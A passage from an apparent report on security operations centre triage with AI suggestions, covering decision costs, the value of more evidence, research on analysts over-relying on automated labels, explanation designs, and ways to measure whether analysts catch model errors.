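For the reset, the expected cost is 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 1 = 2.8, the lowest of the three. If p is the probability of theft, the expected costs are

close = 50p

reset = 1 + 4p

isolate = 6 − 4p

Resetting has the same expected loss as closing when p, the probability of theft, is 1/46 (about 0.02), and the same as isolating when p is 5/8 (about 0.63). Between those values, resetting is best. The analyst could swap the probabilities of stolen credentials and VPN use, or split them evenly, without changing the best response. Resetting would also still be best if the 45% chance of theft shown on the screen were 17 points too low or 42 points too high.

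This works because the reset is a middle course that does little harm when it is unnecessary. If the SOC could only close the alert or isolate the machine, isolating would be best above a probability of about 11%, and each unnecessary isolation would carry a loss of 6, compared with 1 for an unnecessary reset. An SOC can therefore make ties less harmful by giving Tier 1 analysts a response that is easy to reverse.

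The calculation also assumes that a reset costs the same under both harmless explanations. But if a misconfigured tool signs in with this password, a reset would stop the tool and cost 20. The expected cost of a reset would then rise to 5.65, making isolating the machine, at 4.2, the better choice. In that case, the difference between "VPN use" and "misconfigured tool" matters even though both are harmless.

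### How much more evidence is worth

Suppose the analyst could find out for certain whether somebody stole the credentials. If somebody did, the SOC would isolate the machine at a cost of 2. Otherwise, it would close the alert at no cost. The expected cost would be 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 instead of 2.8, so perfect evidence is worth 1.9, which economists call the expected value of perfect information. No real investigation can be worth more, so the analyst should stop before spending that much.

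If 96 seconds of an analyst's time counts as a loss of 0.2, in line with the earlier figures, checking reaches the limit of 1.9 after about 15 minutes. The limit is much shorter when an intruder is active. *Fuzzy to Clear* (Milani, Starr and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry report in which the fastest "breakout", a criminal intruder's move from the first machine to another, took 2 minutes and 7 seconds. If each minute of delay adds 1 to the loss from a real theft, waiting adds an average of 0.45 a minute on top of the analyst's time, and the limit falls to about 3 minutes.

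Resetting the password first avoids most of the loss from delay. Of the 1.9, 1.35 comes from isolating the machine in cases of theft and 0.55 from avoiding unnecessary resets. An analyst who resets the password and then investigates gives up the 0.55 but can still gain much of the 1.35.

Some facts are far more useful to look up than others. The next table uses the original costs again and treats the answer from each lookup as certain.

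| What the analyst finds out | Best response | Expected cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Reset | 2.8 | |
| Whether a tool is misconfigured | Close if yes, reset if no | 2.65 | 0.15 |
| Whether the user was on a VPN | Close if yes, isolate if no | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Whether somebody stole the credentials | Isolate if yes, close if no | 0.9 | 1.9 |

If a quick lookup counts as 0.2, checking the tool's settings isn't worth the time, but checking the VPN is. Real lookups are less certain. If 5% of intruders connect through the same approved VPN, a match still leaves a 5% chance of theft, too high to close the alert. The analyst should therefore reset the password even after a match, and the lookup saves only about 0.5.

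More evidence is most valuable when two responses have similar expected costs, whether or not two labels are about equally likely. With these costs, its value peaks at 2.25 when the chance of theft is about 63%, where resetting and isolating both have an expected cost of 3.5. An analyst who can't get more evidence at that point can choose either response without increasing the expected cost.

The stopping rule is therefore to ask, before each lookup, which results would change the response. If none would, the analyst should act. If some would, the lookup is justified only if its average benefit outweighs the time and delay it adds. Analysts can't work this out for every alert, but an SOC can do it once for each common type and list the one or two lookups worth making.

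### Ways out of a tie

*Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* lists common ways people avoid decisions, including postponing the choice, handing it to someone else and keeping things as they are. An SOC may have good reasons to offer analysts all three options, so it needs to know when an analyst is using one to avoid a decision. None of the studies above tested these options with SOC analysts, so the signs of misuse below are inferred from how each option works.

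| Way out | Sensible use | Misuse | Sign of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader parent label | It covers labels that call for the same response | It covers an attack and a harmless cause | Alerts with the same parent label need opposite responses |
| "Undetermined" | The evidence can't settle the label, and the analyst still chooses a response | Skipping hard alerts | Colleagues can label the same alerts from the fields on the screen |
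| Default after a time limit | The default is the cheapest response for that type of alert | Closing whatever nobody finished | Many alerts end exactly at the limit with most evidence unopened |
| Second analyst | The second person judges before seeing the first answer | Handing over the responsibility | The second person almost never disagrees, or one analyst refers far more alerts than colleagues do |
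| Named missing fact | The answer could change the response | Searching in order to avoid deciding | The response is the same whatever the lookup returns |

A parent label such as "harmless sign-in anomaly" could cover both VPN use and a misconfigured tool if both call for closing the alert. In this example, it would have a 55% probability, higher than stolen credentials, but choosing it for that reason would be a mistake because closing the alert costs eight times as much as a reset. "Unusual login" would certainly be true because it covers all three explanations, but it would only repeat what the detector reported.

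On the same figures, automatically closing an alert like this one when the timer runs out costs 22.5 on average, while resetting the password costs 2.8. A reset would be a bad default for alerts with less than a 2% chance of theft, so the SOC needs different defaults for different types of alert.

An "undetermined" option lets analysts record that nobody knows the label, which is better than forcing a guess that later becomes training data. Choosing it should not by itself close the case. A workable rule would require analysts to record four things: the response taken, the labels still possible, the fact that would decide between them, and who will look again and when. For this alert, the record might read "password reset; stolen credentials or VPN use; waiting for the user to confirm travel; Tier 2 to review at 15:00". If the user never replies, the reviewer can close the case as undetermined,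 and the SOC should exclude it from the examples of harmless activity used to train or calibrate a model.

Layman and Roden's participants rarely chose "I don't know", which is some evidence that analysts won't overuse the option, although the participants had no queue to clear and nobody to blame them for a mistake. In nine replications of earlier consumer studies, described in a forthcoming commentary, Evangelidis found that a no-choice option did not systematically take answers from specific alternatives. With threat labels, the option could still mostly replace one label, because analysts may be more reluctant to accuse a colleague than to blame a VPN. The SOC can check for this by comparing the labels it gives similar alerts before and after it adds the option.

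A second opinion helps if it adds independent information. Suppose it comes from analyst A in the earlier examples, who recognises 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless alerts. The SOC would isolate the machine if A suspects theft and reset the password if not, which lowers the expected cost from 2.8 to about 2.0. But alerts on which a model and an analyst disagree are probably harder than average. With the error rates assumed earlier for harder alerts (40% of attacks missed and 20% of harmless alerts flagged), the saving falls to about 0.26, barely more than the 0.2 a check costs. If A reads the same fields as the first analyst and makes the same mistakes, the saving could be close to zero.

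Fear of blame can lead an analyst to escalate an alert even when doing so is wasteful. Suppose a full Tier 2 investigation costs 3 and always finds the truth. Including the response, escalating costs 3.9, which is worse for the SOC than a reset at 2.8. But suppose the analyst expects a complaint after every unnecessary reset and counts each complaint as 4. With a 55% chance that the reset is unnecessary, it seems to the analyst to cost 2.8 + 0.55 × 4 = 5.0, so escalating looks better. More evidence or training won't change this, but a manager can by approving resets for this type of alert in advance and answering the complaints.

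## Getting analysts to examine the evidence before they accept a label

Analysts who are torn between two labels know they need to look more closely at the evidence. When they see a single plausible label, they have no such warning and may approve it despite evidence against it. Showing that evidence on the screen helps only partly, because people can open it and still not take it in.

### Checking without noticing

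In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, students had to find the cause, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, and order the right repair. They could confirm most causes by opening two to four readings, each shown for 10 seconds. An automated aid proposed diagnoses to 42 students, and the other 14 worked without it. All the students had trained and passed a test, and the researchers warned those with the aid to check its diagnoses.

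The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 without it found the real cause. Of the 18 who followed it, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so skipped checks explain only some of these errors. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about as long as before.

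In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the students had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked them what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed the diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary reading, and four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but it was actually much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway.

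The equivalent for Event #66 would be an analyst who opens the VPN field, which reads 0%, and then remembers it as supporting "VPN use". The SOC's click records would show a thorough check. Requiring analysts to type in the value that supports the label might prevent this, but Manzey and colleagues did not test it.

Half of the 88 students had already seen the aid fail once, at the start of the session. Two of those 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The table divides them by how many correct diagnoses came just before the wrong one.

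| Correct diagnoses just before the wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The overall difference is statistically significant, but one more error among the students who had seen a failure would have made it non-significant. After 20 correct diagnoses, the difference had almost disappeared. Students who had seen a failure did keep checking more, opening 97% of the necessary readings over two hours compared with 92% for the others, even as their trust in the aid recovered. But the same experiments show that people can open a reading without taking it in.

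An SOC could include wrong labels in training, probably more than once, so that analysts experience failures. It would have to tell them which labels were wrong, whereas the students could see that a repair was wrong when a warning light stayed red.

### Making people think before they see the suggestion

Cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine, interrupt a quick judgement so that people think it through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

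People using the simpler designs saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Those using the forcing designs chose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
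| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The forcing designs reduced commission errors, but people still did worse on those meals than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a label first over a button or a delay.

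Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people using the forcing designs rejected correct suggestions more often as well as wrong ones. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, these two effects roughly cancel out. If they were the same size with Microsoft's triage model, which gets 87% of labels right, forcing would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points. It could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were mostly missed attacks.

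Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least. Their evidence is mainly a correlation, in which people who preferred and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Average preference did not differ significantly between the forcing designs (3.6 out of 5) and the simpler ones (3.8). People rated the forcing designs as more complex but not harder to use. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such designs better than consumers. That is plausible for SOC analysts, but a long queue could make them less patient.

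The benefit may also depend on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the replacement ingredient, from 2% to 11% among high scorers. The rise from 3% to 6% among low scorers was not significant. However, both groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient to remove, and Cau (2025) found no significant difference between such groups in accuracy or cognitive load in a loan-approval task. An SOC therefore has little reason to select analysts by personality.

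*Who Does What* cites work suggesting that forcing can increase automation bias in some settings. Forcing also slows every check, so an SOC should test a forcing design on its own past alerts before adopting it.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Another approach is to make the evidence easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this with mazes in which an AI suggested the exit. Across five studies with 731 people, reliance on wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. An explanation helped when it saved people enough of the work of solving the maze themselves.

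*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the related argument that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer. If an AI highlights a path through a maze, anybody can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced it. These explanations can reassure people even when the answer is wrong.

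For the Seattle and Moscow logins, the tool might explain that "VPN use" scored highly because of the provider and the time of day. Analysts could verify the label much more easily if the tool linked to a record showing the user's VPN session at the time of the Moscow login. The link should open the original record, because an LLM's summary of it could contain the same mistake as the label.

Giving people a partial explanation and leaving them to work out the rest seems to work less well than giving them a full one. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People could check the proposed answer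 directly in both tasks, so the result may not apply to explanations that only describe the model's reasoning.

### Explanations in security tools

In *Too Much to Trust*, a 2025 study of AI explanations, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 security staff and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants were willing to accept outputs from a less accurate model if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. They also wanted context about the alert, not just a result.

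A survey of 248 people is large enough to give a fair picture of analysts' opinions if the respondents are typical. But even a larger survey of this kind would not show whether explanations prevent errors, because respondents reported what they would accept and did not have to spot a wrong label. Their willingness to accept less accurate outputs could even be a warning sign, since a wrong label can come with a convincing explanation.

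Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured decisions. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each classified 16 simulated alerts as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. They judged four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation: a confidence display; a written reason of two or three sentences; a description of what would change the AI's recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats; and a confidence bar with a written reason that people could open.

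| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | NASA-TLX workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the result | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence and written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Each percentage is based on 96 decisions, from 24 people with four alerts each, and the gap between the best and worst displays is about 17 decisions. If the decisions were independent, a rough 95% interval for that gap would run from 5 to 29 percentage points. The combined display was therefore probably better than the confidence display, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

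The comparison between the combined display and the written reason is weaker. The same calculation gives an interval from −1 to 23 points, yet Rajhans reports a p-value of 0.002. Comparing people with themselves can make a test more sensitive, but a score based on four alerts can only change in steps of 25 points, so the p-value looks surprisingly small. The paper also doesn't make clear whether each alert appeared with every kind of explanation. If not, some of the differences could arise because some alerts were easier.

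The study also has problems that a larger sample would not fix. Every participant received explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations helped at all. Rajhans also doesn't separate the alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong, so a higher score could mean that people caught more errors or that they followed more good advice. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, which doesn't measure whether people trusted the right recommendations.

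Rajhans recommends different explanations for junior and senior staff, but the evidence is thin because she studied only 12 analysts and 12 students. She calls her guidelines preliminary and asks for larger field studies. She also works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

### Evidence first, evidence against and a second reader

In linear sequential unmasking, a procedure from forensic science, an examiner studies and records the evidence from the crime scene before seeing information that could bias the interpretation. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) proposes an expanded version for mental-health assessments, arguing that awareness of one's own bias is not enough to prevent it. The paper does not test this version in an experiment. An SOC could apply the procedure by showing analysts the login times, VPN field and provider before the model's label. The 30-second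 wait in Buçinca and colleagues' study was similar because it let people study the meal before the suggestion appeared.

Having analysts consider evidence against a label has less research support than some summaries suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits the 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people relied less on an AI when they had to consider why it might be wrong, but none of the three designs compared in that study asked people to do that. The closest evidence from security comes from Rajhans's test of a display showing what would change the result, which came with better decisions than the confidence display but a much higher workload.

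A second analyst who has not seen the model's label can't be misled by it. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had mislabelled when they saw its label, and 17% when they worked without it. Suppose two analysts read every email, and the SOC escalates an email if either of them does. If their errors are independent, the pair would miss about 8% of these attacks when only one analyst sees the label, and about 21% when both do.

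The rule also produces more false alarms. Analysts who saw a correct "not malicious" verdict wrongly reported 14% of harmless emails, and those who saw no verdict reported 35%, so in a pair with one of each, at least one analyst would report about 44%. The SOC could send disagreements to a third person instead of escalating them all. The gain from a second analyst shrinks if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

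The next table compares the designs. The first three rows show average results across Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, compared with showing the suggestion immediately. The fourth row compares Rajhans's display with the confidence display, and the last row uses the calculation above.

| Design | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own label first | 48% instead of 64% | About 33% instead of 28% | An unaided judgement on every alert | More complex, but no harder |
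| Suggestion on request | Same average | Same average | A click, and often an unaided judgement | Same average |
| Evidence first, suggestion later | Same average | Same average | A 30-second wait | Same average |
| Evidence that would change the result | Unknown | Unknown | 21 seconds instead of 18 | 58 instead of 38 |
| Second reader without the label | 8% instead of 46% | 44% instead of 14% | Up to twice the analyst time | A second person's effort |

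### When people know the advice comes from AI

Forcing people to think makes less sense if they already reject too much good advice. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) tested whether naming AI as the source of advice makes people do this. Each of 57 master's students in computer science read eight reports on software flaws, adapted from real ones by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each report came with a recommendation to rate the likelihood of an attack as medium or high. Half the recommendations supposedly came from a human analyst with over 15 years' experience, and half from an established algorithm with high accuracy scores.

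The odds that a student disagreed with the advice were about 1.9 times as high when it supposedly came from AI as when it supposedly came from a human (95% interval 1.3 to 2.8). For example, if students disagreed with 40% of the human's recommendations, they would disagree with about 56% of the AI's. The students did not rate the AI's advice as more biased, so asking analysts whether a tool seems biased might not reveal that they reject its advice more often.

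The researchers had changed half of the recommendations so that they contradicted the Centre's own rating. Disagreement did not differ significantly between the changed and unchanged recommendations (p = 0.07). Students with security experience disagreed less, but they were no better at picking out the changed recommendations.

The extra disagreement is evidence of under-reliance if it applied equally to right and wrong advice, but van Gerwen and colleagues do not report separate rates. If it did, it would have corrected about as many wrong recommendations in their experiment as it overturned right ones. With a model that is right 87% of the time, it would overturn almost seven right labels for every wrong one it corrected.

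Students have less experience than analysts and no responsibility for the outcome. Van Gerwen and colleagues also describe the study as preliminary, and its result differs from that of the earlier X-ray experiment, in which people agreed with algorithmic and human advice about equally often. An SOC should still tell analysts when a label comes from a model, because they need to know which mistakes to expect. Showing how often that kind of label has been right may be a better way to reduce unnecessary rejections.

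### Choosing which comes first

Whether analysts should record their own label before seeing the model's depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the model suggests "VPN use" for two alerts, each with a 10% chance of being an attack. The first alert is for an ordinary employee's account, where a missed attack does 10 units of harm and an unnecessary escalation does 1. The second is for an account that controls a payment system, where both errors do ten times as much harm, since even an unnecessary escalation stops payments.

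We assume that analysts who see the suggestion first miss 46% of attacks and escalate 14% of harmless alerts, as Bono's analysts did after a "not malicious" verdict. With Buçinca and colleagues' designs, people followed wrong advice a quarter less often and rejected right advice nearly a fifth more often. Applying those changes to analysts who choose a label before seeing the suggestion gives 35% of attacks missed and 17% of harmless alerts escalated. We count a check as 0.2 when the suggestion comes first and 0.3 when the analyst's label does, because an unaided judgement takes longer.

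| Choice | Expected cost, routine alert | Expected cost, high-consequence alert |
|---|---|---|
| Close without a check | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Escalate without a check | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| Check, suggestion first | 0.79 | 6.1 |
| Check, label first | 0.80 | 5.3 |

The two kinds of check are about equally good for the routine alert, so the SOC may as well use the quicker one. Label-first is clearly better for the payment system, because the attacks it catches matter much more than the extra time it takes.

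The reduction in missed attacks is the least certain assumption, because it is based on people choosing ingredients rather than analysts judging alerts. For the payment system, label-first has to catch only about 4 more of every 100 attacks labelled "VPN use" to be worthwhile. For the routine alert, it has to catch about 13 more, slightly above the 11 assumed here.

Analysts also need enough time to use label-first. If it made every check take 50% longer, the three analysts in the earlier example could not keep up with their 90 alerts an hour. Using it for one alert in ten would raise the average wait from 1.7 minutes to about 2.5, so the SOC should reserve it for accounts and systems where a mistake would do the most harm.

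## Measuring whether the human check catches errors

An SOC that requires analysts to choose a label before seeing the model's label needs to test whether this helps them catch more attacks. Agreement with the model and overall accuracy are poor measures of this. Both barely change when the human check starts or stops working, because most alerts are harmless and the model labels nearly all of those correctly.

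### High agreement, missed attacks

Suppose 10,000 alerts include 100 attacks, and the model labels 30 of the attacks harmless but makes no other errors. It labels 9,970 alerts correctly, or 99.7%. The table compares four analysts who check all its labels. As before, a missed attack counts as much as ten false alarms.

| What the analyst does | Agreement with the model | Final accuracy | Model's misses caught | Cost of errors |
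|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 100% | 99.7% | 0 of 30 | 300 |
| Corrects every miss and nothing else | 99.7% | 100% | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| Corrects no misses, escalates 30 harmless alerts | 99.7% | 99.4% | 0 of 30 | 330 |
| Corrects 20 misses, escalates 50 harmless alerts | 99.3% | 99.4% | 20 of 30 | 150 |

The analyst who accepts everything always agrees with the model and catches none of its misses. A perfect analyst and one who only adds false alarms both agree with the model 99.7% of the time. The analyst who catches two-thirds of the misses agrees with the model least often of the four and is less accurate than the one who accepts everything, but does half as much harm.

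Stellar Cyber, a security vendor, announced a figure of this kind in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, the company's tool and human analysts reached the same verdict on 99.7% of 138,475 alerts. That leaves about 415 disagreements, and the percentage would be the same whether the tool or the analysts were right about them. If both dismissed a real attack, that alert also counts as a success.

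F1, which combines precision with the hit rate, can mislead too. Bono reports that Microsoft's phishing agent improved analysts' F1 by 77%. He calculated this for the original emails, on which the agent had made no mistakes, and assumed that analysts would check only the emails it called malicious. Analysts would then see no harmless emails, so their precision was 100% however carefully they worked. The control group read every email and had a precision of 42%. When Bono allowed for agent errors at the planted rate, F1 still rose by 48%, but the hit rate was 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference in hit rate was not significant after he adjusted for experience.

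### What field studies have measured

Microsoft also ran a trial of Security Copilot, an assistant that summarises incidents, explains scripts and suggests responses. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) had 147 security professionals work through two simulated attacks and gave a random half of them the assistant. Three of the four tasks had multiple-choice questions.

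| Task | Score with Copilot, out of 5 | Score without | Change in time at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing scripts | 3.97 | 3.54 | 10% faster |
| Reading an incident report | 3.13 | 3.15 | 21% faster |
| Choosing a response | 2.97 | 2.95 | 26% slower |

Overall, professionals with Copilot were 7% more accurate and 22% faster. The three average scores in the table add up to a gain of only about 4%, perhaps because Edelman and colleagues excluded different people from different tasks. The task most like the checking step is choosing a response, and Copilot made professionals slower at it and hardly more accurate. Edelman and colleagues suggest that they were slower because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, a one-page summary for customers, lists the tasks that became faster and omits this one.

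The scores also don't measure whether people caught Copilot's mistakes, because Edelman and colleagues don't separate out the questions it got wrong. The fourth task's scores don't measure this either. Professionals with Copilot wrote incident summaries that contained 6.95 of 15 key facts on average, compared with 4.67 without it. But they could paste in Copilot's own summary, and the LLM that graded the summaries wasn't told to look for unsupported claims. A summary with seven true facts and three false ones could therefore score as well as one with only the seven true facts. False claims are a realistic worry. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained factual errors.

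Speed in daily work is easier to measure than accuracy, because software logs when an analyst opens and closes an incident. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, a Microsoft study, analyses 95,522 incidents from 89 organisations that adopted Copilot and 88 similar ones that did not. By the third month, adopters resolved incidents 30% faster relative to the comparison group. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 50%, and the researchers acknowledge that adopters may have hired staff or bought other tools at the same time. Resolution time would also fall if analysts stopped checking suggestions, and the study has no data on whether their verdicts were right.

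In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding commands and other raw data, or wording a message, and seldom asked for a verdict. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts kept the decision for themselves. But GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, so it could not label each alert as a triage model does. The researchers also did not assess whether its answers were right. A wrong explanation of a command may lead an analyst to dismiss an attack, even if the analyst never asked for a verdict.

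For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations, including seven analysts. The participants rated five risks of using LLMs, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. One manager described how people skip one review because the tool has worked well, then skip another, and the model gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify an LLM's output. Thurner and colleagues point out that others may have done the same without admitting it, so the interviews can't establish how often it happens.

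Analysts may also dislike the checking step. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be either fully human or fully automated rather than shared. This preference does not show which arrangement catches more attacks, but it suggests that an SOC should watch for analysts who effectively automate a shared task by approving every label.

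### Confidence compared with performance

*AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 security professionals and leaders for the vendor Swimlane, in which 92% were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. Bono's analysts accepted about half of the wrong verdicts they saw.

The two results come from different people, and Bono's analysts had an incentive to work quickly. Both results can also be true, because somebody who could find the flaw in a recommendation when asked to look for it may still accept the recommendation in the middle of a queue. In Swimlane's survey, 48% of respondents said they would rely on their own judgement if a recommendation conflicted with the evidence or could disrupt the business. That helps only if they notice the conflict, and many of the students in Manzey and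 colleagues' life-support experiment opened the contradicting readings without noticing the contradiction.

People can also trust themselves more than their colleagues. TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* reports from the same survey that about one in five respondents worried most about their team becoming too reliant on AI.

Edelman and colleagues' trial gives another reason to distrust self-reports. In a separate group of 149 novices, those with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but those without it took only about 5 minutes longer. Some people without Copilot gave up early, which explains part of the gap between the perceived and measured savings.

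Few SOCs seem to have better data of their own. Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing* (2026) reports that about four in five practitioners in a 2026 SANS survey used AI or machine-learning tools, but only about a third of those teams had a defined workflow with consistent validation. Yet in another vendor's survey of 534 security and IT leaders, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 57% wanted proof of an agent's accuracy in their own environment before they would trust it to act alone, and the same proof would also be useful for the analysts who check the agent.

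### Planting alerts with known answers

An SOC can measure how often analysts catch errors by giving them alerts whose correct classification it already knows, some with wrong suggested classifications. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Choose past alerts whose true labels investigators established independently of the model and of the analyst who first handled them.
2. Attach a right suggestion to most of them and a wrong one to the rest.
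3. Have each analyst judge a third of the alerts without a suggestion, a third with the suggestion on screen from the start, and a third with the suggestion only after a first answer. Rotate the thirds between analysts, so that every alert appears in all three forms and nobody judges the same alert twice.
4. Record the first answer where there is one, the final answer and the time taken.
5. Separately, have investigators re-examine a random sample of the alerts that analysts closed in normal work.

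The best wrong suggestions for this test are mistakes the model really made. If there are too few, the SOC can plant errors, as Bono did. For each mislabelled attack, he took the false explanation from a similar harmless email and made sure no detail in it obviously conflicted with the attack.

Rotating the order of conditions matters because people improve with practice. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 24 people with computing backgrounds, none of them professional analysts, look for intrusions in network data. Everyone judged two samples alone and then two with GPT-4's help. They missed fewer intrusions with help, but some of that improvement could come from practice on the first two samples. In a parallel test on phishing emails, 34 people were randomly assigned to work either alone first or with the LLM first. Tariq and colleagues report that people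 also did better alone after working with the LLM, so some practice effects need to be allowed for even when the order is random.

The unlabelled third shows how hard the alerts are to judge. If analysts miss 30% of attacks labelled "VPN use" and 28% of the same attacks without the label, the label causes few of the misses.

Comparing analysts' answers before and after they see a suggestion shows its effect more directly. For example, analysts could classify 100 alerts, see a wrong suggestion on each, and then give a final answer.

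| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 | 18 |
| Wrong | 8 | 12 |

Of the 30 errors that remain, 18 came from people who were right at first and then switched. The other 12 came from people who were wrong from the start, so better training or evidence would help them more than a better display. However, asking for a first answer can itself make people less likely to follow wrong advice, as in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment. An SOC that normally shows the label at once should therefore use the alerts where the label appeared immediately to estimate how often analysts accept wrong labels.

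### Four error rates

The table defines four rates that an SOC should report, with an invented result for 400 answers. The suggestion was wrong for 100 of them and right for 300, and 80 of the 400 alerts were attacks.

| Rate | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions kept ÷ wrong suggestions shown | 30 of 100, or 30% |
| Right suggestions rejected | Right suggestions changed ÷ right suggestions shown | 21 of 300, or 7% |
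| Attacks missed | Attacks closed as harmless ÷ attacks shown | 18 of 80, or 23% |
| Alerts deferred | Alerts left without a final label ÷ alerts shown | 30 of 400, or 8% |

The rates of commission errors and under-reliance don't cover every mistake, because an analyst may replace one wrong label with another. An analyst who changes "VPN use" to "misconfigured tool" on a case of stolen credentials has rejected a wrong suggestion but still missed the attack. An analyst who keeps "VPN use" when a misconfigured tool was responsible has accepted a wrong suggestion but missed no attack. An SOC that cares mainly about intruders should give most weight to the rate of missed attacks, and compare it with the rate when analysts work without automated suggestions.

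Deferred alerts should stay in the totals. Suppose that, of 100 alerts with wrong suggestions, analysts accepted the suggestion on 30 and deferred 15. Leaving out the deferred alerts would raise the acceptance rate from 30% to 35% (30 of 85). More importantly, an analyst who deferred every alert would accept no wrong suggestions and miss no attacks, so the problem would show only in the deferral rate. The SOC should also record what happened to deferred alerts, since an attack left for a day while its alert awaits a second opinion may do as much damage as one that an analyst dismissed.

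Ndichu and colleagues define two more measures that suit a long shift. The uninvestigated rate is the share of alerts on which nobody made any decision. The decline in decision quality is

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

where Q(t) is the analysts' accuracy t hours into the shift. If they get 90% of test alerts right at the start and 82% in the sixth hour, the decline is 8 percentage points. To measure it, the SOC has to spread test alerts through the shift, since a single session in the morning would miss it. The same test also provides the hit and false-alarm rates needed for d′ and c.

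### How many wrong suggestions are enough

If analysts accept 30 of 100 wrong suggestions, the true rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower than 30%. A standard 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of wrong suggestions and z is 1.96. For p = 0.3 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 22% to 40%.

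| Wrong suggestions shown | Accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
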